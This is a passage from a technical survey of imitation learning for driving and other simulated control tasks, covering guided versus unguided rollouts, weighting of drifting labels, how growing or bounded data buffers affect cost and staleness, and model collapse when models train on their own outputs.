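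RoaD raised the score by 0.186 and more than halved the collision rate. Re-rendered human drives raised the score by 0.054 without any of the learner's own states, so a little under a third of RoaD's gain could come from getting used to the simulator's images. More cloning on real drives did not help at all. (The off-road rates are high because the scenes count only the area inside the lane markings as road.)

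Without guidance, most of the improvement disappeared and collisions were no rarer than in the base model, which fits the zero-gradient argument. The score still rose slightly, to 0.485. Familiarity with the simulated images could explain the rise. The sampling temperature of 0.8 could also explain it, if this test used the same setting, because low temperatures sharpen a policy. However, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues do not specify which other parts of the method they kept, in particular whether they still used the recovery blend.

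Choosing among sampled plans was not enough either. Without the blend, RoaD scored about the same as training on re-rendered human drives. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues explain that driving policies learn to be predictable, so their sampled plans resemble one another and may all miss the recorded path. Traffic policies are more varied, and on the traffic benchmark RoaD matched CAT-K without the blend.

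### Giving distant states less weight

A training method can also leave the rollout unchanged and give less weight to less reliable labels. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (Elliker, Read and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Drift-Corrected Imitation Learning (DCIL). Its policy simulates the Belgian railway network in 30-second steps, moving each train forward 0, 1 or 2 stations along its route at each step. The simulated arrival times determine the predicted delays. The "expert" is the record of how real trains moved.

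In training, the policy starts from a recorded moment and moves the trains itself for a few minutes. The program then labels each train's state with the movement that brings it closest to its next recorded station. The label is 0 if the train is already there or further ahead, 1 if it is one station behind, and 2 if it is two or more stations behind. Each label counts in training with the weight

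w = 1 / (1 + α·ψ^β)

where ψ is the number of stations between the simulated train and its next recorded position, and α and β set how quickly the weight falls. For their best model, α was 0.8 and β was 2. A train with ψ = 0 then has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0.56 at one station, 0.24 at two and 0.05 at five. Since ψ refers to the *next* recorded position, a train that is exactly where it should be also has a weight of only 0.56 at the moment it is due to move on by one station.

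Elliker and colleagues trained on earlier data and tested forecasts for 2024. The table gives the average error of a Transformer trained in two ways. Both versions simulate 50 possible futures and use the median.

| Minutes ahead | Behavioural cloning (s) | DCIL (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 7.6% |
| 5–10 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 8.3% |
| 10–15 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 8.0% |
| 15–20 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 7.5% |
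| 20–25 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 6.6% |
| 25–30 | 87.8 | 83.4 | 5.0% |
| All | 56.2 | 52.2 | 7.0% |

If DCIL slows compounding error, its advantage should grow with the length of the forecast. The advantage grows from 1.8 to 5.1 seconds as forecasts lengthen to 25 minutes, but it doesn't grow beyond that. As a percentage, it shrinks after the first ten minutes. One possible reason is that the training rollouts lasted only ten steps, or five minutes, so the policy was never trained in the states it reaches near the end of a half-hour forecast.

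The comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the cloned policy needed an extra rule that DCIL did not. Its trains sometimes stopped permanently, much like the robot arm that never left its rest pose, until Elliker and colleagues added a rule that kept the probability of moving from falling while a train waited. It is unclear how much the weighting contributes, since the search over settings tried only 0.5 and 0.8 for α, never zero. With a smaller network, DCIL reduced the overall error only from 59.1 to 57.8 seconds.

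### Letting the policy drift

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, question whether rollouts have to stay near the recording at all. Their model receives a map and the positions of nearby road users and proposes several possible paths for a car over the next six seconds. Training works as follows:

1. The model proposes its paths from a recorded state, and the program selects the one closest to the recorded path.
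2. The car follows the selected path for two seconds.
3. The model plans again from wherever the car has ended up. The label is the remaining four seconds of the recorded path.
4. The car drives on for another two seconds, and the last two seconds of the recording serve as the label for a third plan.

Nothing pulls the car back between these steps. The program also treats each plan as a separate training example, so the error of a later plan cannot change an earlier one. Otherwise the model could reduce its later errors by adjusting its first plan to reach an easier starting point, instead of learning to recover. The "regret" in the title refers to this adjustment. Models trained with later errors affecting earlier plans had the fewest collisions when they replanned at exactly the interval used in training. Models trained without this effect also did well when they replanned more often.

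The table compares the method with ordinary training on recorded states when the model replans every half second:

| Data set | Collision rate, ordinary training | Collision rate, drifting rollouts | Off-road rate, ordinary training | Off-road rate, drifting rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.3% | 8.6% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.7% | 15.1% |

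When each model planned once and followed that plan for all six seconds, the two had nearly identical collision rates on nuScenes (2.97% and 2.96%). With frequent replanning, they were equally safe for the first 1.5 seconds, and then the difference in safety grew. The method therefore improved how the model handled its own earlier errors, but not its predictions from recorded states.

Training on labels that lead back to the original path could also have made the car swerve, so Yadav and colleagues counted how often it exceeded comfort limits. Violations of the limit on jerk, which measures how quickly acceleration changes, fell from 0.44% to 0.10%.

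Yadav and colleagues' rollouts are more constrained than CAT-K's unguided ones, which may explain why their results seem to contradict CAT-K's, where unguided rollouts ruined the policy. At the start, the program selects the path closest to the recording, so if the recorded car turns left, the simulated one will usually turn left too. The last label also comes after only four seconds of driving, which limits how far the car can stray, and the model keeps training on recorded states throughout. CAT-K's rollouts last eight seconds, and in its unguided versions nothing prevents a car from taking the wrong road. The goals also differ, because a traffic policy has to reproduce the full variety of human behaviour, which the corrections can distort, while a single car can drive safely with less variety.

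### Where a recording stops being a useful guide

A label taken from a recorded demonstration can be useless even when the learner's car is in the right lane, because the recorded movement was right for a particular time as well as a particular place. In an invented example, a human drives at a steady 10 metres per second and passes through a gap between two crossing cars. The learner follows the same line but is two seconds late, and so 20 metres behind. To match the human's recorded position three seconds later, it has to cover 50 metres in that time, at an average of almost 17 metres per second. Even if it does, it may reach the crossing after the gap has closed.

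Most driving simulators make timing errors worse, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the learner does. Yadav and colleagues tried controlling these vehicles with a prediction model, but the model also received each vehicle's recorded destination, so the vehicles moved almost exactly as they had in the recordings.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides practical evidence of these limits. It describes a driving policy that came third in a 2026 competition held in AlpaSim. The policy learns mainly from a program that uses a map to label states the policy has reached, as in DAgger. During development, the team also tried using more of the human recordings. Directly imitating the human drives in the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also tried using the human's path as the steering target, or the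 human's pace as the speed target, in states the policy had reached. These variants made no measurable difference to the score, but each added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car caused a collision or left the road. Most of these tests used a single training run on earlier versions of the policy.

Even making the car wait exactly where the human had, and for just as long, did not help, because it sometimes set off late and a replayed vehicle ran into it from behind. The final method takes only one quantity from the recording, the human's sideways position within the lane. It withholds the label if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off its reference path, or if it could return only by turning too sharply.

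Gao and colleagues found recordings very useful close to the recorded path. They also train on recorded scenes in which the car appears up to a metre to one side or turned by a few degrees, and they use the human's actual path as the label. Removing these examples lowered the score by 0.063, even though all the labelled rollouts remained in the training set.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that even very small corrections can help. They examine why leading driving models fail at ordinary turns in simulators. In 71 failed turns, a program rotated each of the model's plans by the difference between the car's heading and that of the human path, typically less than two degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns, compared with only 3 when the plans were rotated by the same angles in random directions. This shows that a recorded path contains the right correction for many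 small heading errors. However, the program made these corrections while the car was driving and did not change the model, so training on them may not work equally well.

### The states that guidance leaves out

Guidance keeps the labels sensible, but it also keeps the learner out of some of the states it will reach when it drives alone. Da Col and colleagues criticise RoaD for tying its training data to the demonstrated states in this way, and they also object that labels from recordings become more biased the further the policy strays. They argue instead for their own method, OPTED, in which a stronger model labels unguided rollouts.

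Liao and colleagues described the same trade-off between relevant states and reliable labels for language-model teachers. The experiment with different values of K measures it directly for traffic simulation, where intermediate values gave the best results. Labels get worse much sooner when they come from a recording instead of a teacher, because a recording cannot respond to what the learner does.

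OPTED scored higher, with both of the driving policies tested, than a version of RoaD that contained only the recovery blend. Both policies produce a single plan for each situation, so there were no 64 samples to choose from. Whether this omission matters depends on whether the blend was on in RoaD's own test without guidance, which is unclear. If it was on, the blend alone helps little, and OPTED was compared with a much weakened method. If it was off, nobody has measured what the blend achieves by itself in RoaD's setting. Da Col and colleagues also report that their version's recovery paths were often poor or unsafe, which is a fair criticism of blending two paths without checking what lies between them.

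*LaWanle* gives more independent evidence that the choice of states matters. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on recovery data, made by pushing the car off its line at a turn and labelling the way back. The policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better on any of three benchmarks on the turns it drove by itself. The engineers had chosen the deviations, and learning to correct them did not carry over to the errors the policy made on its own. RoaD's rollouts are closer to those errors because the policy proposes the plans, but the guidance still stops a slow drift before it fully develops.

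### Reconstructed scenes and a second simulator

Engineers have another reason to keep rollouts near the recorded path when a policy drives from images. AlpaSim reconstructs its scenes using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs. The views look realistic from the recorded path but get worse away from it. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues consider this loss of quality negligible in their guided training rollouts, but a policy in an unguided rollout may see smeared or distorted images just when it most needs to learn how to recover. Their tests therefore ignore any incident more than 4 metres from the recorded path, and they acknowledge that artefacts still cause some of the incidents they count. Far from the path, recordings provide neither reliable labels nor reliable images.

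A policy may also learn to rely on image flaws that no real camera produces. To reduce this risk, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues froze the parts of the network that process images. They then tested the policy in 75 unseen scenes with dense traffic, built with a different technique, a neural radiance field (NeRF).

| Training | Driving score, same technique as in training | Driving score, NeRF |
|---|---|---|
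| Base model | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Re-rendered human drives | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| RoaD | 0.75 | 0.58 |

RoaD's gain over the base model fell from 0.47 to 0.25, so roughly half of it remained after the change. The gain from re-rendered human drives fell from 0.14 to 0.02, which suggests that those drives had mostly taught the policy what the simulator's images look like. The RoaD figure of 0.75 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between repeated test drives. Both kinds of scene come from recorded journeys, so the test covers a change of images but not driving on a real road.

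## What a growing data pool does to cost, balance and relevance

Most of the methods in the previous sections collect new rollouts in every round and add them to the old ones. Even if every label is correct, training takes longer as the pool grows. The demonstrations and the latest rollouts each become a smaller part of the data, and a growing share of the stored states comes from policies that are no longer used. Deleting old data avoids some of this, but the policy may then repeat mistakes it had stopped making.

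### The cost of keeping everything

If each round adds m examples and the program then goes through the whole pool once, it processes

m + 2m + … + Nm = mN(N + 1)/2

examples over N rounds. In Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues added about 1,000 examples in each of 20 rounds. Their pool ended at 20,000 examples, and one pass per round would come to 210,000 example visits. Forty rounds would take 820,000, so doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the training. The driving and labelling only double.

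The program also visits the laps unevenly. It goes through the first lap 20 times and the last lap once, so the first five laps receive 43% of all visits and the last five 7%. This matters only if each policy continues from the previous one's weights rather than starting from scratch, because the oldest laps have then had far more chances to influence it.

Even so, training can take up little of the total time. Da Col and colleagues spent 17 hours fine-tuning their student VaVAM with OPTED, in about 104 rounds of 32 rollouts. Nearly all of that time went into simulation, and one update over 512 stored rollouts took 6 seconds. They delete older rollouts, but if they had kept all 3,338 and the time per update had grown in proportion, the last update would have taken about 39 seconds and the whole run would have been about 25 minutes longer. Storage can be a tighter limit than training time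 when every example contains camera images.

An engineer can also fix the amount of training in advance. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues keep every sample from five rounds of rollouts, but each training run after the first lasts 19,500 steps of 128 samples, regardless of the pool's size. The final run took about an hour on a single graphics processor. Because the amount of training is fixed, each stored sample is used less often as the pool grows.

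### How the balance changes

In the simplest form of DAgger, the expert drives in the first round and the learner drives in all the others. If every round adds the same amount of data, the expert's driving makes up 1/N of the pool after N rounds, and so does the newest batch. After 20 rounds, each accounts for 5%, and the other 90% comes from the learner's earlier policies.

Letting the expert share control slows this dilution. Over 20 rounds, the expert chooses about 10% of all actions if its probability of choosing each one halves every round, and 44% if that probability falls by a tenth every round. A large initial set of demonstrations has a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds, so the original data still made up half of their final pool.

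How much the dilution matters depends on who labels the new states. In DAgger the expert labels all of them, so only the share of states visited by the expert falls. When the learner's own actions serve as labels, the share of expert labels falls too.

### Staleness

After N equal rounds, the states in the pool follow approximately the average of all the past state distributions:

(d_π₁ + d_π₂ + … + d_π_N) / N

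The current policy visits a different mix of states from the one in the stored data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is off centre 30% of the time in the first round and that this share halves each round. By the fifth round the car is off centre 1.9% of the time, but 11.6% of the stored states are off centre. A flexible network may benefit from the extra examples of recovery, but a small one may lose accuracy near the centre, where the car now spends nearly all its time.

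Stale data can also leave gaps in coverage. When a player first gets past an obstacle, it enters parts of the stage that no earlier policy reached, so only the newest batches contain examples from them.

The effect on learning is more direct when the program clones successful runs, because the stored actions then reflect the old policy's preferences. In the earlier example with two actions, cloning the first round's successes raised the share of the better action, A, from 50% to 75%, and A made up 90% of the second round's successes. If the program trains on equal batches from both rounds, the new policy chooses A only 82.5% of the time, the average of 75% and 90%. The table continues the calculation.

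| Rounds | Share of A, newest successes only | Share of A, equal batches from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 93.4% |

When trained on the full pool, the policy needs 26 rounds to reach the share that it reaches in three when trained on the newest data alone. However, the calculation leaves out sampling noise, which a larger pool would reduce.

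### Mario stuck against an obstacle

An early policy can fill the pool with many copies of one failure. In Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 examples per round. A completed stage gave about 150 of them. Because the program chose five actions a second, a player stuck against an obstacle until the 60-second limit could give up to 300 nearly identical examples.

The final player covered an average of 2,980 units per stage when the learner took full control from the second round on, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the early rounds without the expert produced too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. In their account, a little help from the expert still let the learner reach those places, but also freed Mario to collect more varied data. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the difference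 is under 2%. However, when the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round, the player learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

### When adding data makes the policy worse

DAgger guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good. Finding it requires enough test runs to compare all the policies, so many people use the last one, which has trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the last policy can be the worst.

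Their condition depends on two properties of the problem. Let F(y, x) be the average loss of policy x on the states that policy y reaches. The *curvature*, α, measures how strongly F curves upwards as x changes. The *sensitivity*, L, limits how much the slope of F in x can change when y changes, and it is large if a small change of policy leads to very different states. The stability constant is

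θ = L/α

If θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the last policy's excess loss shrinks at least as fast as N^(2(θ−1)), up to a constant factor. For θ = 0.5, this rate is 1/N. For θ = 0.9, 1,000 rounds reduce the bound only to a quarter of its initial value. If θ is above 1, the policies can diverge.

Cheng and Boots prove the second part with a task of two steps. The policy is a single number x, which it outputs at both steps without looking at the state. The first output moves the system from 0 to the state θx. The cost is the squared difference between this state and the second output, so x = 0 is perfect. The expert's label is always the current state, which is the correct answer. After each round, the best fit to the pool is the average of all the labels so far. With θ = 10 and a starting value of 1:

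- The first policy reaches state 10, so the second policy is 10.
- The second policy reaches state 100, so the third is (10 + 100)/2 = 55.
- The third reaches state 550, so the fourth is (10 + 100 + 550)/3 = 220.

Every label is correct and the program deletes nothing, but the policy moves further from zero. DAgger would return the first policy, because it has the lowest cost of the four. With θ = 0.5, the same procedure gives 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching zero.

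The failure depends on the policy not receiving the state as input. A policy that did receive it would reproduce the label exactly and have no error. The example proves that divergence is possible, but it does not show how often θ exceeds 1 in real tasks, and θ is hard even to estimate for a neural network.

One remedy is to let the expert choose a fixed share q of the actions in every round. The guarantee then requires q to exceed (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T). With θ = 2 and a horizon of 100 steps, that is 99.3%, which leaves the learner almost no actions to choose. The other remedy is much less demanding. It adds a term to the training loss for the expert's own states, with a weight λ greater than θ − 1. With θ = 2, the expert's states must count for at least as much as the learner's. The last policy is then safe to use, but with a somewhat larger error. Plain DAgger lets the weight of the expert's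 states fall to 1/N, so their stabilising effect gradually disappears.

### Why deletion also has a price

The simplest fix for stale data is to train only on recent rollouts, but DAgger's proof relies on each new policy fitting *all* the past data. Without that, the policy can keep returning to earlier mistakes. For example, a driving policy might drift right in one round and learn to correct this, then drift left in the next. If the engineer has deleted the first round's data by then, the policy may learn to correct the leftward drift but start drifting right again.

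We can calculate the loss exactly in the game from the section on DAgger, where a player names a number and loses its squared distance from a target. Suppose the targets alternate between 0 and 1. A player who remembers only the latest target and names it is always wrong and loses 1 per round. A player who names the average of all past targets soon stays close to ½ and loses about ¼ per round, which is the best any fixed number can do.

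Remembering does not have to mean storing, though. Ross and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds for any no-regret learner. One such learner is *online gradient descent*, which takes one step on each new loss and then discards it. In the game, it can move from its current number x_i towards the new target y_i as follows:

x_{i+1} = x_i + (y_i − x_i)/i

This is exactly the average of all the targets so far, although the player has stored only one number. Later targets cannot overwrite earlier ones because the steps shrink. If a network trains on the latest batch with steps of constant size, it can overwrite what it learned from earlier batches.

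### Buffers in use

A *bounded buffer* is a compromise between keeping all the data and keeping only the newest batch. *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning* (Blukis, Brukhim and colleagues, 2018) uses a version called DAggerFM, for "fixed memory". The drone receives instructions such as "go to the right side of the rock" along with camera images, which would soon have filled the computer's memory if all of them were kept. The network first trains on 3,500 expert flights, and a sample of these fills the buffer. In each round the program replaces some flights, chosen at random, with new ones labelled by the expert, and trains for one pass. Blukis and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up DAgger's guarantee.

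The buffer apparently held 520 flights, with 20 replaced in each of 100 rounds. A flight has an even chance of surviving about 18 rounds. By the end, only about 10 of the original 520 expert flights remain, making up 2% of the buffer. If the program had kept every flight, the expert flights would have made up 21% of a pool of 2,520. A fixed-size buffer can therefore dilute the expert data faster than unlimited growth does, unless the engineer protects the demonstrations from deletion.

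The policy completed 83.5% of its test flights, compared with 87.9% for the expert, which shows that a small buffer can be enough. Blukis and colleagues also observed that the stored data made training more stable, but they did not compare the buffer with a full pool.

Two more recent methods discard the oldest data first. OPTED's buffer holds the 512 most recent rollouts. Each round adds 32, so a rollout stays for 16 rounds and the newest batch always makes up 6.25% of the data. Da Col and colleagues argue that the training states therefore follow the student's own distribution as it improves. Their teacher does not change, so a label would not become outdated even if it stayed in the buffer longer. They used the same buffer for the recovery method they compared with OPTED, so the buffer does not explain OPTED's higher scores.

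DCIL, the method for predicting railway delays, also has a fixed-capacity buffer that discards the oldest examples first. Elliker and colleagues keep examples for several rounds to get more training out of each simulation. Each example's weight depends on its distance from the recording and stays the same while the example is in the buffer, so it guards against doubtful labels but not against staleness.

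*Lao Siji* keeps all its data and controls the balance when it draws samples for training. The pool contains about 314,000 samples from the policy's rollouts and 173,000 from human driving logs, so random sampling would make rollouts nearly two thirds of every batch. In the last stage of training, Gao and colleagues set the rollouts' share at about one third, so human driving remains the majority however many rollouts they add. They also restart from the original weights in every round, which prevents the oldest data from gaining influence through repeated training.

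| Method | What the pool holds | What it discards | Newest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Everything | Nothing | 1/N of the pool |
| DAggerFM | Probably 520 flights | Random flights | About 4% |
| OPTED | 512 rollouts | The oldest | 6.25% |
| DCIL | A fixed number of states | The oldest | Fixed once the buffer is full |
| *Lao Siji* | Everything, drawn in fixed shares | Nothing | Shrinks within the rollouts' share |

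The case for each of these designs rests mostly on reasoning. None of the results above compare the same policy trained with and without deletion, so they cannot show which design is best.

*Lao Siji* shows how quickly further rounds can stop helping. Five rounds of rollouts raised the policy's score by 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rounds added about 0.115 and the next three together only 0.027. The last round changed the score by −0.006, too little to distinguish from chance. Stale data could be one reason, but the policy may also have had few correctable mistakes left.

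### Keeping the useful states

An example's age is a crude measure of its value. A rare recovery from ten rounds ago may be more useful than the newest hour of uneventful driving, and Pomerleau already accounted for this in his replacement rules for ALVINN.

In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the program stores only states connected with a mistake. The policy drives in simulation, and the program picks out states linked to failures, risky moments and conflicts with other road users. It then searches a fixed library of paths for a better action. If it finds one that would work, it adds the state and that path to the training data. Otherwise it drops the state, because any label would be misleading.

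Gong and colleagues also mix earlier corrections into every later round of training to guard against forgetting. Each update changes which mistakes the policy makes, and the new corrections could overwrite the old ones. Within a few rounds, a planner of moderate quality became one of the best on the driving benchmark nuPlan, with especially large gains on a set of difficult scenes. The search for better paths contributed to this result, as did the selection and the replay of old corrections.

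Selecting mistakes also changes the balance of the data. If a car makes mistakes in 2% of its states on the road, and the pool contains equal numbers of mistakes and ordinary states, mistakes are 25 times as common in the pool as on the road. The engineer may want this, but the average loss over the pool no longer estimates the loss on the road.

Gao and colleagues provide direct evidence that some additional data are useless or harmful. In one test on an earlier version of their policy, removing a block of additional imitation samples raised the score by 0.033. In another, they added states the policy had reached, with no target path and only a penalty for coming too close to obstacles and road edges. These states raised the score of a policy without a teacher by 0.111. Most of that gain disappeared when the penalty was off, so the states helped little without some form of supervision.

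### More rollouts, newer rollouts and longer training

RoaD provides the clearest measurements of what more data and fresher data contribute. It trains a policy to clone its own rollouts, which are guided by a recording. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested the effect of stale data in traffic simulation by varying how often they replaced the rollouts during training.

| New rollouts collected | Realism score |
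|---|---|
| Never (original model) | 0.7653 |
| Once, before training | 0.7664 |
| Every two passes through the data | 0.7669 |
| Continuously | 0.7673 |

Collecting data once gave a little over half of the total improvement. Fresher data helped further, but the differences are tiny and some component scores do not follow the same order. Guided rollouts may also understate the effect of stale data, because they stay close to the recordings whichever policy produces them and so should become outdated more slowly than unguided ones.

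The experiments on the policy that drives from camera images varied the number of rollouts per scene, the number of collections and the length of training. The standard version uses three rollouts for each of 8,251 scenes, one collection and 4,200 training steps. Each of the other versions changes one of these settings.

| Version | Driving score (km between incidents) | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Average distance driven (m) |
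|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% | 147 |
| 1 rollout per scene | 0.590 | 3.4% | 20.9% | 143 |
| 9 rollouts per scene | 0.632 | 2.6% | 20.8% | 148 |
| Two collections | 0.661 | 4.2% | 19.7% | 158 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.617 | 2.5% | 21.5% | 148 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.610 | 4.2% | 20.4% | 150 |

Going from one rollout per scene to three clearly improved performance. Going from three to nine required about 275 more hours of simulated driving and made almost no difference. The additional rollouts could still be useful, because the number of training steps stayed the same. The standard version goes through its data about once in 4,200 steps, so the version with nine rollouts would have seen only about a third of its data. When Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested the policy on the scenes it had trained on, performance kept rising as they added rollouts. Repeated drives through one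 scene may therefore teach the policy mostly about that scene.

The second collection produced the highest score in the table, but it raised the collision rate from 2.4% to 4.2%. This increase does not show in the score, which weights leaving the road and hitting a vehicle equally and increases with distance driven. The share of test drives that ended in either kind of incident rose slightly, from 23.4% to 23.9%, but the score still improved because the car drove 7% further on average.

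Longer training alone could explain the increase in collisions after the second round of self-generated data. The second collection also brought a second period of training, and the policy that trained for 10,000 steps on the first collection had the same collision rate of 4.2%. The higher score after two collections is some evidence in favour of fresh rollouts, since 10,000 steps on the old ones lowered the score slightly. Each policy appears to have been trained only once, so the comparison is far from conclusive.

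Garcia-Cobo and colleagues think long training probably hurts because the policy no longer trains on the human driving it originally learned from. This would be the extreme case of dilution, with the share of human driving at zero. They did not test this explanation by mixing the human data back in.

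## Label errors that pass from one training round to the next

In DAgger, the expert's label for a state stays correct even if the current policy no longer reaches that state. If the labels instead come from earlier versions of the learner, they may be wrong. For example, if an early policy steers slightly too far right in a bend, its rollouts record that angle as the correct one. The next policy learns that angle and adds its own error, and the resulting angle becomes a training label for the policy after it.

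Researchers have studied how errors pass from one training round to the next mostly in *generative models*, which learn to produce text, images or other data that resemble their training examples. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the decline caused by training on earlier models' output *model collapse*. In its early stage, a model loses the rare cases, or *tails*, of the original data. In the late stage, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. The paper gives three causes: a finite sample misses some rare cases, which is enough on its own to cause collapse; the model may be unable to represent the data exactly; and training may not find the best version of the model.

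### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a program starts with 10 values from a bell curve. It computes their mean and variance, draws 10 new values from the bell curve with that mean and variance, discards the old values and repeats. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance is certain to shrink towards zero in the end.

The variance tends to shrink over successive rounds, even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply. If one round halves the variance and the next raises it by half, 75% of the original is left. With 10 values per round, the variance typically falls by about 11% each time, so a tenth of it remains after 20 rounds. With 100 values per round, the same loss takes about 227 rounds. The mean also shifts at random in every round, with no tendency to return to its original value.

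If the values were the distances drivers leave when passing a parked car, a policy trained this way would eventually leave almost the same distance every time, and that distance would probably be wrong.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. In each round, they trained a model on the previous model's continuations of Wikipedia text. Later models predicted real text clearly worse than the first, but the decline was minor when each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text. The models generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling freely. This search narrows the output by itself, so chance losses were not the only reason for the narrowing.

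### Replace, accumulate or subsample

Most early studies of model collapse deleted all the old data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping all the data, using a linear regression simple enough to solve exactly.

Each of T inputs is a list of d numbers. Its correct label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σ². Round 1 fits the weights to the correct labels by least squares. In every later round, the latest model labels the same T inputs, again with random noise. Let ŵ_n be the fitted weights after round n, and let e_n be the error that the noise in round n adds to a fit on that round's labels alone.

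If each new batch *replaces* the old one, then

ŵ_n = ŵ_{n−1} + e_n

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After n rounds the expected squared error is c·n, where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, trained only on real labels. (This value of c holds for independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance.)

If the batches *accumulate*, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches, because every batch has the same inputs. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵ_{n−1}, and the newest gives ŵ_{n−1} + e_n. Therefore

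ŵ_n = [(n − 1)·ŵ_{n−1} + ŵ_{n−1} + e_n] / n = ŵ_{n−1} + e_n/n

Each new error now counts only 1/n, and its square 1/n², so the expected squared error is

c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6

The sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. A third version replaces all the old labels but makes the new batch as large as the accumulated pool would have been. Its error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit. Accumulation therefore helps partly because it keeps the old labels, not just because it provides more data.

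| Rounds | Error under replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |
| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.64c |

Accumulation limits the damage, but in this model the error never falls below c. The later labels contain no new information about the correct weights.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in neural networks. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse under replacement but stayed as good or improved slightly under accumulation. Image models still got worse under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

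Accumulation makes every round of training longer than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore tested a compromise that keeps everything but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including the bell curve and language models, the error lay between those of the other two regimes. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. They also calculated what full accumulation does to the bell curve. With m new values per round, the expected variance settles at

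original variance × sin(π/√m) / (π/√m)

which is 84% of the original for m = 10 and 98% for m = 100.

A buffer that discards the oldest data first eventually loses all the real labels, so the error never stops growing. When the regression is extended to a buffer of the 16 newest batches, the error grows by about 0.014c per round, some 70 times slower than under replacement. OPTED has a buffer of this length but avoids the problem because a fixed teacher supplies its labels.

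### The dispute over accumulation

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, and some disagreements arise from different definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all real data, but that losing rare cases is a real threat.

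*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that simply mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent degradation, and that the best weight for the synthetic data can be close to zero. This is compatible with the regression bound, where the errors in the new labels are random and average out as batches get larger. *Strong Model Collapse* considers synthetic labels that are systematically wrong. If the correct steering angle is 0 degrees and a fifth of the labels are 5 degrees, a least-squares fit gives 1 degree, and more data in the same proportions will not change that.

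*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies accumulation for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the logarithmic loss. If the family of models is smooth enough, the fitted model stays close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. This requires enough new samples in each round, but the required number grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also gives examples of families that are not smooth enough, in which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being bad, even though all the original data are still in the pool.

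By late 2026 the positions had moved closer together. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that a fixed proportion of mismatched synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even with the step-by-step training used for neural networks. It attributes the error to mixing real and synthetic data and shows that a two-stage training schedule can eliminate it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the field in similar terms: the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the data set grows, and accumulating data helps only under certain conditions.

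### What is different about a policy

In the regression, every round uses the same inputs, and each input has a real label. A policy's errors also determine which states enter the pool, so the expert's labels may be scarce in the states where the learner needs them.

The lane-keeping example shows how scarce human labels are off centre. Suppose a human records 1,000 steps, 1% of them off centre, and the learner adds 1,000 self-labelled steps per round, 30% of them off centre. After five rounds, human labels make up 17% of the whole pool but only 0.7% of the off-centre steps (10 of 1,510). Accumulating data keeps a model near its first fit, which in the regression came from real data. In lane keeping, nearly all the early off-centre labels record what the first policy did there, so keeping them preserves its mistakes.

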